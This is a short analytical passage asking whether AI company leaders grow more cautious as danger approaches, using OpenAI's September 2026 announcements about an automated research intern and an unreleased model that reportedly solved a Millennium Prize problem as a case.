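*Leaders may change once they think the danger is near.* The older cases understate future restraint if fear makes leaders more careful, and overstate it if a chance of dominance makes them bolder. OpenAI was more cautious in 2026 than in 2024, which is some evidence that fear makes leaders more careful. In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern and raised serious safety questions about AI that helps build its successors. Two days later it revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Its leaders grew more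 alarmed and more successful in the same week, and the record is too short to tell whether the alarm or the success will affect them more.
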